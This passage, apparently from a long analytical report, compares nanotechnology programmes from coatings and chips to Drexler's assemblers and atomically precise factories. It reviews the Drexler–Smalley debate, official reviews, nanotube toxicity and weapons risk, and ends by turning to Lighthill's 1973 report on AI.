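Scaling up is a bigger difficulty. At 93 per cent a step, a hundred placements in a row would succeed less than once in a thousand tries. Correcting errors would help, and Blue and colleagues have begun to do this by retrieving silicon atoms that came loose and stayed on the surface. The carbon work also needs a vacuum and a temperature of 4 K (−269 °C). *Roadmap on Atomic-scale Semiconductor Devices* (2025) observes that the design of these microscopes has barely changed since 1982, and that they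 will need "dramatic re-engineering" before they are useful for manufacturing. If that is achieved, the early products will probably be small and valuable, such as parts for quantum computers.

### DNA and other self-assembly

Self-assembly works by what MIT Technology Review's *It's a Small, Small, Small, Small World* calls selective "stickiness". Two molecules tend to join in a particular way if one has a bump where the other has a hollow, or a positive charge where the other has a negative one. DNA is especially convenient because its four bases pair by simple rules. In DNA origami, a designer writes the sequences of many short strands so that each binds two or more distant parts of a long strand and pulls them together. The designer then mixes the strands in solution, where vast numbers of copies fold at once.

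A probe microscope gives close control over one object, whereas self-assembly produces many objects with looser control. Designing for self-assembly also requires foreseeing which parts might stick together. If the parts bind too indiscriminately, according to the same article, stirring them together produces "messy blobs". Drexler says that soft, self-assembling structures are difficult to design but fairly simple to make, while hard machines would be simple to design but nobody can make them yet.

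MNT Weekly Delta (2026), an unsigned digest and so a weak source, covers DNA nanotechnology in mid-2026. It lists design rules from the University of Texas at Austin for folding DNA origami faster and with fewer failures, and a computational framework for structures about a micrometre across. These improve the manufacture of DNA objects, but there is no sign yet of the objects manufacturing anything else. The most plausible benefits are medical. Drexler has described layered packages that could enter a cell, detect which genes are active and respond, though he expects the early devices to matter less than ordinary synthetic biology.

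Self-assembly also appears outside this programme. Soane claimed that his trouser treatment used it, and the three-legged molecules in the CBN experiments attach themselves to the silicon, some of them upright.

### The assemblers of *Engines of Creation*

Drexler's 1986 book described mobile assemblers that would follow instructions to hold reactive molecules against a growing object and bond them to it. An assembler could also build new tools for itself and more assemblers. Zyvex Labs, a company founded to pursue the idea, described the assembler as the "primary technological goal" of molecular nanotechnology.

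Living cells are the main evidence that an assembler is possible, since they contain molecular machines and one cell can give rise to a whole organism. They show that molecular machines can exist, which falls far short of showing that a machine could build a very wide range of non-living products. Nobody has built an assembler. *Nanomedicine, Volume I* predicted that the first simple one would be large and very slow, perhaps a modified probe microscope of the kind Zyvex was working on in 1998. A full assembler would allow immense material abundance, and the idea of one is also the source of the grey goo scenario.

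### The factory in *Nanosystems*

*Nanosystems* (Drexler, 1992) set out a different system in much greater technical detail. It relies on mechanosynthesis, in which mechanical devices guide chemical reactions. In ordinary chemistry, molecules in a liquid collide at random, and a chemist chooses ingredients and conditions so that the desired reaction predominates. In mechanosynthesis, a machine holds a reactive molecule and brings it to one spot, keeping it out of reach of the sites where other reactions could occur. Drexler had argued since 1981 that this was feasible because heat makes typical structures vibrate by only a modest fraction of the distance between atoms, so a tool could still be positioned at the right atom.

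Open Philanthropy lists the main design figures. The machines would position reactive molecules to within about 0.1 nanometres, slightly less than the distance between the two carbon atoms in CBN's pairs. Each device would perform more than a million operations a second, and the whole system would assemble a one-kilogram object in under 10,000 seconds (about two and three-quarter hours).

Drexler explained to Open Philanthropy how he arrived at a million operations a second, a rate that is so high because the distances are so small. If molecules pass through a device at ten centimetres a second, spaced a nanometre apart, 100 million of them arrive every second. He divided this by 100 to allow for the machinery that would have to join the small parts into larger ones.

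Building a kilogram takes more machinery. A kilogram of carbon contains about 5 × 10²⁵ atoms, so one device adding a million atoms a second would need more than a trillion years. To finish in 10,000 seconds, a factory would need about five thousand trillion such devices. Freitas and Merkle, leading advocates of the idea, write in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (2004) that thousands of the proposed arms would fit into a cubic micrometre. At a thousand per cubic micrometre, the factory's arms would fill about a teaspoon, not counting the space needed for power, cooling and conveyors.

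The factory would build its product from progressively larger blocks. Freitas and Merkle describe a system with ten stages, which would first sort small molecules from a solution. Fixed mills would turn the molecules into blocks up to about a micrometre across, and programmable arms would then join these into larger blocks, with bigger and slower machines at each stage. Drexler compared this to a car made of a thousand pieces, each made of a thousand smaller pieces, and so on, with only ten levels of assembly between the car and its molecules. The worked example produces its kilogram in about an hour, well within the headline limit.

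All these figures are calculations, and nobody has demonstrated a system that meets them. The book says the capabilities "appear to be both physically possible and practically realizable", according to a reader who posted the list on Slashdot. Drexler calls the method theoretical applied science, which means working out from known physics what future machines could do, even though no one has the tools to build them.

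Experiments have begun to test parts of the design. Moriarty noted in 2005 that researchers had not yet carried out the most basic reaction in *Nanosystems*, mechanically removing a single hydrogen atom. The CBN researchers have now reported doing it. They also position their molecules to within less than 0.1 nanometres, which matches the design figure for precision. However, they use a large instrument at 4 K, while the design uses arms perhaps a hundred nanometres long. Their other results fall far short of the design figures. Their largest carbon pattern has 18 atoms, and the error rate in the careful experiments was between 3 and 16 per cent a step, compared with the one in a trillion that Drexler has suggested for his assembler arms.

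No one is building the factory itself. The Nanofactory Collaboration, a group that hoped to make one out of diamond-like materials, describes its goal in the past tense, although it cites a 2025 publication as the first comprehensive account of a way to reach it. The Foresight Institute expects that a working factory would lower the cost of most products towards that of their raw materials and energy, or tens of cents per kilogram, leaving aside patents and regulation. Drexler thought it could cut the power needed for a given amount of computing by a factor of roughly a million.

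### Why Drexler separates the two

Drexler says that in *Engines of Creation* he tried to estimate the outer limit of what might be possible, by considering what people could make with machines made by other machines, and so on through several generations. In *Nanosystems*, he says, he used a stricter standard of proof and argued for a smaller range of ingredients and products.

The machinery also differs. An assembler moves around and can copy itself, whereas the factory uses specialised devices that stay in place, none of which could make another on its own. Drexler therefore says that grey goo has "nothing to do with" factory-style machinery. He also says that APM includes no "universal assembler". That phrase appears in a section heading in *Engines of Creation*, although the text of the book cautions that assemblers "will not be able to build everything that could exist". *Nanomedicine,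 Volume I* reports that the phrase appears nowhere in *Nanosystems*.

Drexler benefits from this distinction because it lets him say that some of his critics attacked the wrong book. The distinction also became sharper over time. The publisher's description of *Nanosystems* calls molecular manufacturing "the key to implementing molecular nanotechnologies", and in a popular account from 1991 Drexler called the robot arm on the production line a "general-purpose assembler". Critics in those years therefore had some excuse for confusing the two.

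Drexler distinguished roaming machines from fixed ones in his 1992 design, before Smalley's criticisms, so he did not invent the distinction as a reply. It matters more for accidents than for deliberate misuse, because the whole factory could produce another factory, in about an hour according to Freitas and Merkle.

### Six programmes, four tests

The table applies the tests of goal, method, evidence and consequences to all six programmes as they stood in 2026.

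| Programme | Goal | Method | Evidence of feasibility | Consequences of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nanoscale materials and coatings | Materials with better properties | Bulk chemistry and processing | Many products on sale | Better versions of existing goods; new particles to test for safety |
| Nanoscale electronics | Smaller, faster, more efficient devices | Patterning whole wafers with light, then etching and adding layers | Mass production | More computing for less power |
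| Moving atoms with probe microscopes | Chosen atoms in chosen places | One instrument working on one site at a time | Small laboratory structures, including 18 carbon atoms bonded in a set pattern | Research tools and devices of very high value |
| DNA nanotechnology and other self-assembly | Designed molecular structures in large numbers | Molecules that bind to matching partners in solution | An active laboratory field | New medical tools; perhaps simple molecular machinery |
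| Molecular nanotechnology | A very wide range of products | Mobile assemblers that can build more assemblers | Analogy with living cells; no assembler | Material abundance; new weapons; possibly grey goo |
| APM | Large products from data files | Fixed machines that guide reactive molecules and join blocks | Detailed calculations; a few of the basic reactions in the laboratory | Radically cheaper goods and computing; new weapons in quantity |

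Products on sale are evidence only for materials and electronics, while the most dramatic consequences would come from molecular nanotechnology and APM. Averaging over the whole table gives the impression that nanotechnology is fairly well proven and fairly momentous, which isn't true of any row.

### Routes to the factory

The programmes are less separate than they look in the table. Both probe microscopy and DNA nanotechnology are possible routes to APM, and experts disagree about which is better. When Open Philanthropy interviewed several of them around 2015, Drexler, Richard Jones and Adam Marblestone, then at MIT, preferred the "soft" route through self-assembling biomolecules. Moriarty was more enthusiastic about the "hard" route, in which microscopes put atoms in place.

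Drexler would begin with a sort of 3D printer made of biomolecules and working in liquid. Its head would move in steps of about a nanometre, controlled by light signals. It would remove a protective chemical group from a chosen spot, and molecules drifting past would bind there. Drexler says people often misunderstand this and think the printer would pick up molecules and place them. Such printers would make better machines, which would gradually take over the liquid's functions. These machines might first control where a molecule goes while random motion still oriented it. Eventually the machinery would work without liquid. The last chapter of *Nanosystems* works out a route of this kind backwards, from the finished factory to devices in solution.

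Jones doubts that such a route would end in hard machines. In a 2005 debate at Nottingham, he argued that advanced molecular machinery would probably follow nature's design principles and would not consist of scaled-down gears and bearings. If so, soft machines would improve without becoming hard ones. Drexler's plan is least detailed on the change from wet systems to dry ones, and he told Open Philanthropy that he had not written much about it.

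Moriarty's preference has more experimental support now than when he gave it. In 2005 he wrote that *Nanosystems* lacked a "low-level machine language", by which he meant the detailed chemistry for particular materials, and that no experimental programme existed to develop it. The CBN papers supply a little of this chemistry for carbon and silicon. Freitas and Merkle are among the co-authors, and Biostasis' *Mechanosynthesis* traces the experiments back to more than two decades of theoretical work. But neither route has yet made large numbers of objects with precision. The hard route still depends on a big microscope working on one site at a time. A soft system can make enormous numbers of objects, but Drexler concedes that his printer would not be stiff enough to position small molecules accurately.

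The two routes also share a technique, despite their different names. Drexler's plan for the printer is to uncover one spot and let molecules drift in, and researchers already put phosphorus into silicon this way with a probe microscope.

Dividing the field into six separate programmes would also misdescribe it. Cowie and colleagues use a microscope to perform mechanosynthesis, and they mention faster and more efficient electronic and quantum devices as the benefits. Their method belongs to one row of the table, their vocabulary to another and their stated purpose largely to a third. Even the term "atomically precise manufacturing" has begun to broaden in meaning. The 2025 roadmap uses it for patterning semiconductors with a microscope tip, which could succeed completely without anyone building the kind of factory Drexler described.

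## Feasibility and safety arguments about nanotechnology

Bill Joy published the essay "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us" in the April 2000 issue of *Wired*, less than three months after President Clinton announced the NNI. Joy was worried about genetic engineering, robotics and nanotechnology because each might produce things that copy themselves. He relied on Drexler's *Engines of Creation* and its grey goo scenario for his discussion of nanotechnology, and he proposed that people give up the most dangerous lines of research.

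Joy also explained how he became worried. He had known Drexler's ideas since the 1980s, but physicists had convinced him that they would not work, or at least not soon. Then in 1999 he heard that molecular electronics, which uses single molecules as switches and wires, had become practical. He changed his mind about nanotechnology and went back to Drexler's book. A working molecular switch is some evidence that very small devices are possible, but it is weak support for fears of grey goo, which needs a machine that can find its own raw materials in the open and turn them into a copy of itself.

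### Fear and funding

Supporters of the NNI worried that the public would reason the other way, and conclude that coatings and chips were dangerous because assemblers were. In October 2000 Smalley told a reporter that the country should not let a "fuzzy-minded nightmare dream" scare it away from nanotechnology. Drexler later quoted the remark in an open letter to him. Michael Crichton's novel *Prey*, about a swarm of nanorobots, came out in 2002. Physics World's *The future of nanotechnology* (2004) attributed much of the public's doubt about the field to grey goo. Toumey's *Narratives for Nanotech* (2004) drew on America's experience with genetically modified foods and other new technologies for clues to how people would react.

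It is hard to tell how frightened people were. In late 2003 Smalley spoke to about 700 school pupils in the Houston area, who had written essays on "Why I Am a Nanogeek". He read the thirty best essays. Nearly half assumed that self-replicating nanobots were possible, and most of the writers were deeply worried about them.

Adults who had heard something about current research had other concerns. The National Research Council summarised a 2005 study in Cleveland, Dallas and Spokane in which participants worried about voluntary safety standards, political pressure on regulators and industry's past record. The requests of a 20-person British citizens' jury included labels on products containing manufactured nanoparticles. Grey goo doesn't appear in either summary, though the organisers' briefings may have steered people towards products already on sale.

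Smalley responded to the fear by arguing that assemblers were impossible. To defend public money for coatings and chips, he only had to show that nobody was spending it on assemblers, which would have been much easier. The science writer Philip Ball gave both kinds of reason for dismissing grey goo. He believed that Drexler's nanobots would not work, but he also knew that they far exceeded current abilities and that no one was seriously trying to make them. Only the first reason could rule out grey goo permanently, and it was also the hardest to establish.

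Drexler had argued since 1986 that the potential for abuse made vigorous research by the United States and its allies imperative. He warned Smalley that calming the public with false claims of impossibility would lead to a backlash. Smalley also wanted the research to go ahead, but because he thought the danger was imaginary.

### Fat fingers and sticky fingers

Smalley set out his case in *Scientific American* in September 2001. He wrote that in an ordinary chemical reaction, between five and fifteen atoms near the reaction site move together in a space about a nanometre across. An assembler would need a separate manipulator for each atom to control the reaction completely, but the manipulators would also be made of atoms, so they could not all fit. He called this the fat fingers problem. He also described a sticky fingers problem: an atom would often stick to its manipulator, which could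 then not release it in the right place. He concluded that "self-replicating, mechanical nanobots are simply not possible in our world."

Drexler and several colleagues replied later that year, and Freitas and Merkle, who had helped write the reply, gave a fuller version in 2004. They said that many reactions have only two reactants. An experimenter can fix one to a surface and bring the other to it on a single tip, as Ho and Lee had already done with a scanning tunnelling microscope. If small molecules proved too hard to handle, ordinary chemistry could supply parts of 10 to 100 atoms for the machines to join. They accepted that sticky fingers would make some reactions fail but saw no reason to think that all of them would. Their main example was the ribosome, which builds proteins in living cells one amino acid at a time. They argued that neither problem can be fundamental, because the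 ribosome has neither.

The ribosome is a good counterexample to the claim that positional assembly can never work. It is less useful for judging what else could be assembled in the same way, because it makes one class of molecule, in water, from parts that other cell machinery prepares.

The two sides also assumed very different assembler speeds. Smalley imagined an assembler that placed a billion atoms a second, and calculated that self-replicating assemblers could multiply within a minute into a population able to make a substantial amount of material almost instantly. *Nanosystems* proposed a million operations a second. At that rate Smalley's minute becomes about 17 hours, which is still alarming if the machines are loose, but his figure of a billion atoms a second did not come from Drexler's design.

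Freitas and Merkle were also too confident. They noted that 45 years had passed between the first hand-operated mechanical replicator, a set of blocks built in 1957, and the first automatic one, made of LEGO in 2002. They then added 45 years to the early 1970s, when biologists had assembled a living amoeba from parts of other amoebae, and got a date of 2015 to 2019 for the first molecular assembler or nanofactory. Nobody built one. They had little reason to expect the interval between two mechanical replicators to apply to molecular machinery. Like Joy, they drew a conclusion about one programme from results in another.

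### The exchange of 2003

In April 2003 Drexler sent Smalley his open letter, with copies to several dozen researchers, decision makers and journalists. He accused Smalley of attacking a straw man. He wrote that his proposal had always been to position reactive molecules, and that "like enzymes and ribosomes, proposed assemblers neither have nor need these 'Smalley fingers'". He cited his own papers going back to 1981 and called for an independent scientific review of molecular manufacturing.

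Drexler was largely right about the fingers. A Physics World article that was quite critical of him correctly described his method as "moving reactive molecular fragments into position". But Smalley had some excuse, because people often described the idea as building "atom by atom". Drexler later told Open Philanthropy that this phrase was a technically inaccurate popularisation.

*Chemical & Engineering News*, the magazine of the American Chemical Society, printed the letter on 1 December 2003 with three more. Smalley began his answer to Drexler by apologising for any offence and said that reading *Engines of Creation* in 1991 had led him into nanotechnology. He was pleased they agreed that fingers placing single atoms would not work. But he thought the same objection applied to larger building blocks, because a reactive molecule contains several atoms and each could go astray.

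He then agreed that an assembler using something like an enzyme could do precise chemistry, but asked where the enzymes would come from, whether there was a living cell inside the nanobot, and how it would detect damaged enzymes that needed replacing. Enzymes and ribosomes work only in water, he said, so they cannot make anything that is chemically unstable in water. Living things cannot make a crystal of silicon, or steel, copper or aluminium. A water-based assembler therefore could not build a laser or a fast computer memory, and a dry one would need a kind of chemistry that had "eluded us for centuries".

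Smalley had misread the comparison. Drexler had mentioned enzymes as examples of things that work without fingers, and he did not plan to use them in his machines. He replied that his factories had "no enzymes, no living cells, no swarms of roaming, replicating nanobots". They would have computers, conveyors and positioning devices of various sizes, with backups for parts that failed.

He called the chemistry inside them "machine-phase", another name for mechanosynthesis. He argued that the machine prevents most unwanted reactions by controlling which molecules meet and where. Chemical groups placed next to the reaction site could serve some of the functions that a solvent or catalyst serves in a flask.

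Holding the molecules in place should also make a reaction faster. Drexler said that vibration would bring them together in the best orientation more than a trillion times a second. At his design speed of a million steps a second, each step would allow about a million collisions, so a reaction that failed in most collisions could still succeed in almost every step.

The magazine printed his picture of a reaction that deposits carbon. A tool pushes a reactive carbon group into a strained double bond on the workpiece, twists by 90 degrees to break half of the double bond that still holds the carbon to the tool, and pulls to break the rest. His answer to the "sticky fingers" problem is to choose a reaction in which the bond to the tool is the one that breaks.

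Smalley said that Drexler had stopped talking about real chemistry and gone back to his "mechanical world". He argued that a robot arm controls only a few directions of movement, while the course of a reaction depends on the positions of all the atoms involved. Pushing two molecules together would usually produce a reaction, but not the intended one. Drexler had said that if one set of conditions gave the wrong product, the designer should choose other conditions or another product. Smalley replied that he had never seen a convincing argument that the list of reliable reactions would be anything but "a very, very short list". Doing better, he said, would require a large, flexible group of atoms, much like an enzyme, to guide the reactants, and that would require a liquid.

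Smalley took Drexler's failure to provide a working strategy as a tacit admission that the idea could not work. This inference is weak, because an unfinished plan may still be feasible. Smalley ended his letter with the school essays, telling Drexler, "You and people around you have scared our children."

### Which design, which chemistry

Smalley and Drexler were often talking about different machines. Smalley wrote throughout about a self-replicating nanobot, which is close to the assembler of *Engines of Creation*. Drexler began by defending "assemblers" and, when Smalley asked how one would work, described the factory of *Nanosystems*. He presented this as a clarification, but a reader who knew only *Engines of Creation* could reasonably feel that he had changed the subject.

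Freitas and Merkle pointed out that Smalley's "fat fingers" and "sticky fingers" objections apply to mechanosynthesis, not self-replication. A factory of fixed machines depends on mechanosynthesis as much as a free-moving assembler does. If Smalley was right that very few reactions would work, replacing assemblers with a factory would not solve the problem.

| Smalley's objection | Against the mobile assembler | Against the factory |
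|---|---|---|
| There is no room for a finger on every atom | Fails, since the design has no such fingers | Fails for the same reason |
| Molecules will stick to the tool | A real question about chemistry | The same question |
| Enzymes need water | Fails unless the assembler uses enzymes | Fails, since the factory has none |
| A nanobot could not supply, check and repair its own tools | A serious difficulty | Weaker, since conveyors and backup parts could do this |
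| Few reactions will work reliably under mechanical control | A real question about chemistry | The same question |
| Self-replicating nanobots frighten people | Relevant | Mostly beside the point, since its machines stay put |

The philosopher Otávio Bueno asked in the title of a paper, listed in Schummer and Baird's *Nanotech Challenges* (2004), whether this was a case of "incommensurability", meaning that the two sides' concepts differed too much to compare directly. They understood each other on the length of the list, at least. Drexler thought that ordinary chemistry, with its metals, semiconductors, diamond and nanotubes, showed how much would be available once positional control was added, while Smalley thought hardly any of it would remain available. Experiments can settle this disagreement by testing each reaction.

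Hardly anyone had done those experiments in 2003. In recent work with inverted microscopes at CBN Nano Technologies, researchers used single molecules as tools in a vacuum. This is evidence against Smalley's view that precise control requires something like an enzyme in a liquid. But a tool that worked well on one silicon surface often failed on another. Stickiness is evidently a real problem that chemists can sometimes solve. They have now proven more reactions than they had in 2003, but still only a few.

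Smalley's claim that controlled synthesis needs water was the weakest part of his case. In *Drexler challenges opponents of nanotechnology* (2004), Drexler observed that some scientists endorsed Smalley's conclusion, but he had heard of none willing to endorse this argument. Drexler was not a neutral judge of his own support, but the National Research Council also mentioned enzymes that work at pressures and temperatures outside the normal range for life, and noted that the protein complex that makes oxygen in photosynthesis does not operate in a watery environment.

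### From an exchange to a boundary

Kaplan and Radin (2011), in *Bounding an emerging technology*, treat the exchange between Drexler and Smalley as part of a political negotiation over what nanotechnology means, whose research counts as nanotechnology and who may speak for it. They use the term "para-scientific media" for publications such as *Chemical & Engineering News*, which sit between research journals and the general press. They argue that these media reduced a complex set of uncertainties to two polarised views and presented the two men as their representatives.

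The magazine's opening question shows how this happened. The magazine asked whether "molecular assemblers" were physically possible, and defined them as devices that could carry out precise reactions "in almost any environment". That definition fits the roaming assembler but not a factory, which only has to work in an interior it controls, so the question left out the design that Drexler considered better supported. The format also left little room for a third answer, such as that mechanosynthesis might work for some materials and not others, which is roughly what the physicist Philip Moriarty later told Open Philanthropy.

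People then thought the exchange had settled the debate, but they disagreed about who was right. The New Atlantis wrote the following year that no one had been able to sustain a scientific case against Drexler's version of nanotechnology. The Royal Society used the same letters in a report that dismissed molecular manufacturing. None of the people Open Philanthropy interviewed a decade later suggested that the letters had settled whether APM was feasible.

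The exchange probably confirmed Drexler's exclusion more than it caused it. The law, which left out the study of molecular manufacturing, took effect on 3 December 2003, two days after the date on the magazine's cover, and Congress had agreed on the wording before that. Smalley's 2001 article could have influenced the law more, but there is no direct evidence that it did.

### Two official reviews

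In 2003 the British science minister, Lord Sainsbury, commissioned a study of nanotechnology from the Royal Society and the Royal Academy of Engineering. In Physics World, a member of the working group described its task as an independent assessment of possible effects on health, safety and the environment, and of social and ethical issues. The result was the Royal Society's *Nanoscience and nanotechnologies* (2004).

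Open Philanthropy found that the working group's report discussed molecular manufacturing on only two pages. Those pages cited the Drexler–Smalley letters, one paper by Drexler and Chris Phoenix of the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, and the opinion of the Harvard chemist George Whitesides. Ball quotes Whitesides calling Drexler's assemblers "less the solution of a problem than the hope for a miracle". The working group wrote that it had found nothing in peer-reviewed journals to suggest that such machines were possible, and that it had seen no interest from mainstream scientists or industry.

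Drexler had in fact published a paper called "Molecular manufacturing" in the *Philosophical Transactions of the Royal Society* in 1995. He listed it in his open letter, which was included in the correspondence the working group cited. The group may have meant that such papers contained calculations but no experimental evidence, which would have been fair, but it should have said so. A lack of interest among mainstream scientists is weak evidence about physics, particularly when some of them had other reasons for trying to distance themselves from the subject.

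The American review came out in 2006. Congress had asked the National Research Council whether molecular self-assembly was feasible for making materials and devices. The committee quickly answered yes for both, since manufacturers already used it to make membranes and medical sensors. It then chose to also consider systems that could build complex products with molecular precision, a topic close to the question Congress had dropped.

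The committee explained that simple self-assembly would not be enough for this because it cannot correct errors. The chance of a fatal mistake grows with the number of parts, and beyond some level of complexity almost nothing is built correctly. The proposed factories would need very low error rates, very high speeds and almost no wasted energy. The committee noted that Drexler had given technical arguments for all of these, and according to Open Philanthropy, the committee identified no specific flaw in his calculations. But too few experiments existed to check them, and the committee concluded that nobody could reliably predict the range of reactions, error rates, speed or efficiency that such systems would eventually achieve.

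The committee described Drexler's work as outside the mainstream of both science, which looks for new knowledge, and engineering, which usually designs things that people can build soon. It suggested that the work belonged with Konstantin Tsiolkovsky's 1903 study of space rockets and present-day studies of space elevators. Rockets have since reached space, but nobody has built a space elevator.

The forum essay *Is Molecular Nanotechnology "Scientific"?* argues that a subject can fall outside conventional science without having been refuted. It responds to people who call molecular nanotechnology pseudoscience because no one has seen an assembler. The essay accepts that Drexler's reasoning from known science could contain a hidden flaw, but says a critic has to find it.

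The National Research Council drew one careful inference from another programme, chipmaking. Wires in computer chips were then about 90 nanometres wide, and if chipmakers kept halving the smallest dimension every five years, they would reach the scale of atoms in about 40 years. The committee took this as a sign that industry might eventually pattern some structures with atomic precision, but warned that silicon transistors would stop working before they got that small. It did not infer that anyone could make cheap computers or buildings from molecules.

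Both reviews found little experimental support for molecular manufacturing, but they drew different conclusions from this. The American committee's conclusion is better supported, because the absence of experiments is a reason to do some. The committee recommended funding researchers who could produce demonstrations connected to the theoretical models. Nine years later, Open Philanthropy found no focused research effort aimed at APM, although work on related topics was active.

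### Particles in the body

The Royal Society was much more concerned about nanoparticles, which it described as one small area of nanotechnologies. It called for immediate research on the particles' effects on health and the environment, and recommended ways to control people's exposure.

The National Research Council agreed that the subject needed more research. It found some evidence that engineered nanomaterials could harm laboratory animals, but not enough for a rigorous risk assessment, and it considered precautions sensible in the meantime. In 2006 only 3.7 per cent of the NNI's budget went to research on environmental, health and safety effects. The same law had asked the committee to consider guidelines for self-replicating nanoscale machines and their release into nature, but the committee's conclusions on responsible development concentrated on nanomaterials and on involving the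 public.

In 2008, Craig Poland, Ken Donaldson and colleagues published one of the best-known experiments, a pilot study in *Nature Nanotechnology*. They tested whether carbon nanotubes, which are long and thin like asbestos fibres, would also behave like asbestos. They injected long, fairly straight nanotubes into the abdominal cavities of some mice and short or tangled ones into others, and used long and short asbestos fibres for comparison. The lining of the abdominal cavity resembles the lining around the lungs, where asbestos can cause the cancer mesothelioma.

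Within a week the long nanotubes had caused inflammation and granulomas, which are clumps of immune cells that form around material the body cannot clear. Long asbestos fibres had similar effects. The short or tangled nanotubes caused a much weaker reaction, probably because immune cells can swallow a short fibre or a small tangle but not a fibre longer than they are.

The study was too short to show whether nanotubes cause cancer. Injecting the fibres also bypassed the lungs, so it could not show how many would reach the lining if an animal breathed them in. In 2014, experts convened by the International Agency for Research on Cancer classified one long, rigid type, called MWCNT-7, as possibly carcinogenic to humans, mainly because it caused tumours in rodents. They thought the evidence on other nanotubes was too limited to classify them. In a Japanese study published in 2016, rats that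 breathed MWCNT-7 for two years developed more lung cancers, though not mesothelioma.

So the answer to "are carbon nanotubes dangerous?" depends on which nanotubes, and "is nanotechnology dangerous?" is a much worse question.

### Size as a guide to hazard

Regulators still have to decide which materials to examine. The European Commission defines a nanomaterial by how many of its particles have a dimension between 1 and 100 nanometres. The long and the tangled nanotubes in the 2008 experiment both meet this definition because they are nanometres wide, but only the long ones behaved like asbestos. The difference lay in length and shape, and the harmful length was more than a hundred times the definition's upper limit. Many asbestos fibres are thicker than 100 nanometres and would not count as nano-sized.

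There were earlier signs of this problem. In 2005 David Warheit, a toxicologist at the chemical company DuPont, gave the National Research Council committee a presentation on lung exposure. Its title suggested that particle size and surface area might be no more important than surface characteristics. DuPont had a commercial interest in the answer. But a 2006 review of quantum dots (tiny semiconductor crystals) also found that their toxicity depended on their physical and chemical properties and their surroundings.

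Andrew Maynard, who had worked on nanoparticle safety for years, once supported a regulatory definition of engineered nanomaterials but changed his mind. In *Nature* in July 2011, shortly before the Commission adopted its first definition, he argued that no single definition would capture what matters for risk, and that a fixed size limit could be based more on politics than on science. He proposed that regulators instead list the properties that affect how a material behaves in the body, and look more closely at any material whose values for those properties pass certain trigger points.

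The Commission based its definition on size without regard to hazard, which is reasonable because the definition is supposed to identify materials so that particular laws can then require labels or tests. Size is also easier to measure consistently than most of the properties on a list like Maynard's, and companies need to know in advance whether a rule applies to them. The definition may be good enough for deciding which companies must submit information. It becomes misleading when someone treats "contains nanomaterials" as a warning or "contains no nanomaterials" as reassurance.

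More procedures do not necessarily solve this. In *Too Enabling to Fail*, Surber (2025) studied how Europe used laws, codes of conduct, standards and public consultations to try to make nanotechnology safe while promoting it. He describes a paradox in which uncertainty grew as these tools multiplied.

### Weapons and replicators

The dangers of APM come from what a factory could make and how fast, so toxicity tests do not measure them. In *Nanosystems*, Drexler claimed that a production system could double its own capital stock in under 10,000 seconds. At that rate, one factory could become about 400 in a day if someone kept supplying materials, power and space. The factories would look ordinary and be under their owners' control, but the owners might want to use them to make weapons.

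Open Philanthropy gave reasons why this could be worse than existing industry. The factories would use abundant raw materials and could make almost everything that modern industry makes. Designers could build and test new parts on the spot, which might speed up weapons development. Open Philanthropy guessed that the most worrying products would include new drones and uranium-enrichment centrifuges that were much easier to produce. One state might attack another to stop it getting the technology first, and a small group might be able to arm itself cheaply. Drexler suggested that manufacturers could limit factories to a range of products that excluded weapons. That might help against careless or ordinary users, but it would do little about a government that built its own factories.

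Phoenix and Drexler addressed a different danger, grey goo, in "Safe exponential manufacturing", the 2004 paper that the Royal Society cited. They argued that a productive factory doesn't need self-replicating machines that can survive on their own. Its machines don't have to move about, live off natural materials or evolve. To make grey goo, somebody would have to add all of these abilities on purpose, which would be very difficult and bring little benefit. They thought governments should prohibit such machines anyway, but were more concerned about weapons, because these would be easier to build and more likely to attract money.

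This is a good argument against accidental grey goo from a factory. It does less to rule out grey goo made deliberately, and Phoenix told Open Philanthropy that someone would probably try to make it eventually. Physics World presented the paper as a change of position, reporting that Drexler had "recently declared" that self-replicating machines were not necessary. He had published the factory design twelve years earlier, but he had also made the replicators famous, and most people had not heard of the factory.

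Smalley and his critics could therefore both be partly right, and the danger could remain. If mechanosynthesis cannot work beyond a few reactions, both the nanobot and the weapons factory are impossible. If only the nanobot is impossible, perhaps because nothing so small could carry everything it needs, the factory may still be possible. Freitas and Merkle complained that talk of impossibility conveniently reduced the risks of nanotechnology to ones such as inhaling particles. They were right, but their complaint matters only if the factory is feasible, and nobody has shown that either.

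When Open Philanthropy looked into the field in 2015, it had to choose which of these subjects to study. It was interested in global catastrophic risks. It knew of arguments that APM and molecular nanotechnology could cause a global catastrophe, but knew of no such arguments about other forms of nanotechnology. It therefore excluded nanoparticles, which could make many people ill without threatening civilisation. It chose APM over molecular nanotechnology because Drexler said the evidence for APM was stronger. It also had the impression that governments and philanthropists were giving APM little attention, whereas the NNI already had a budget of about $1.5 billion.

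The choice was sensible for a funder with that aim, though the second reason relies on a claim by the person who proposed both technologies. Open Philanthropy acknowledged that it had not examined the technical arguments in detail and was unsure whether faster progress towards APM would be desirable.

Its interviewees agreed that, unless a government developed APM in secret, a sudden jump in dangerous capabilities was extremely unlikely to surprise someone who watched the field closely. But in 2015 there was hardly any field called APM to watch, so the early signs would have to come from DNA nanotechnology and probe microscopy, which Open Philanthropy had set aside as sources of catastrophe in their own right.

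## The programmes called AI and AGI

Open Philanthropy had to decide which kind of nanotechnology to study. Britain's Science Research Council had faced a similar problem with artificial intelligence in 1972, when researchers from several disciplines were sending it more and more grant applications under that name. Its chairman asked Sir James Lighthill, a Cambridge mathematician known for his work on fluids, for an independent view. Lighthill spent two months reading the literature and consulting researchers, and the Council published his report in 1973.

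### Lighthill's three categories

The *Lighthill Report* (1973) sorted AI research by its long-term purpose. Category A was advanced automation, machines that would replace people at particular tasks such as reading printed characters, translating or assembling products. Category C was computer-based study of the central nervous system, in which researchers modelled memory or part of the visual cortex and compared the model with experimental data. Lighthill thought both had clear aims and some respectable results, though fewer than people had hoped. But they had little to do with each other. Automation was closest to control engineering, and the study of the nervous system was closest to biology and psychology.

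If anything held the field together, it was category B, which stood for both "bridge" and "building robots". By a robot Lighthill meant any device or program that mimicked human abilities without doing useful work. This definition included Terry Winograd's program at MIT, which conversed about coloured blocks on an imaginary table top, but excluded industrial robots on production lines. Lighthill thought the main justification for building robots was that it could supply ideas to the other two categories, but concluded that this wasn't working. He predicted that AI would break up over the next 25 years, as each successful part moved closer to its own field of application.

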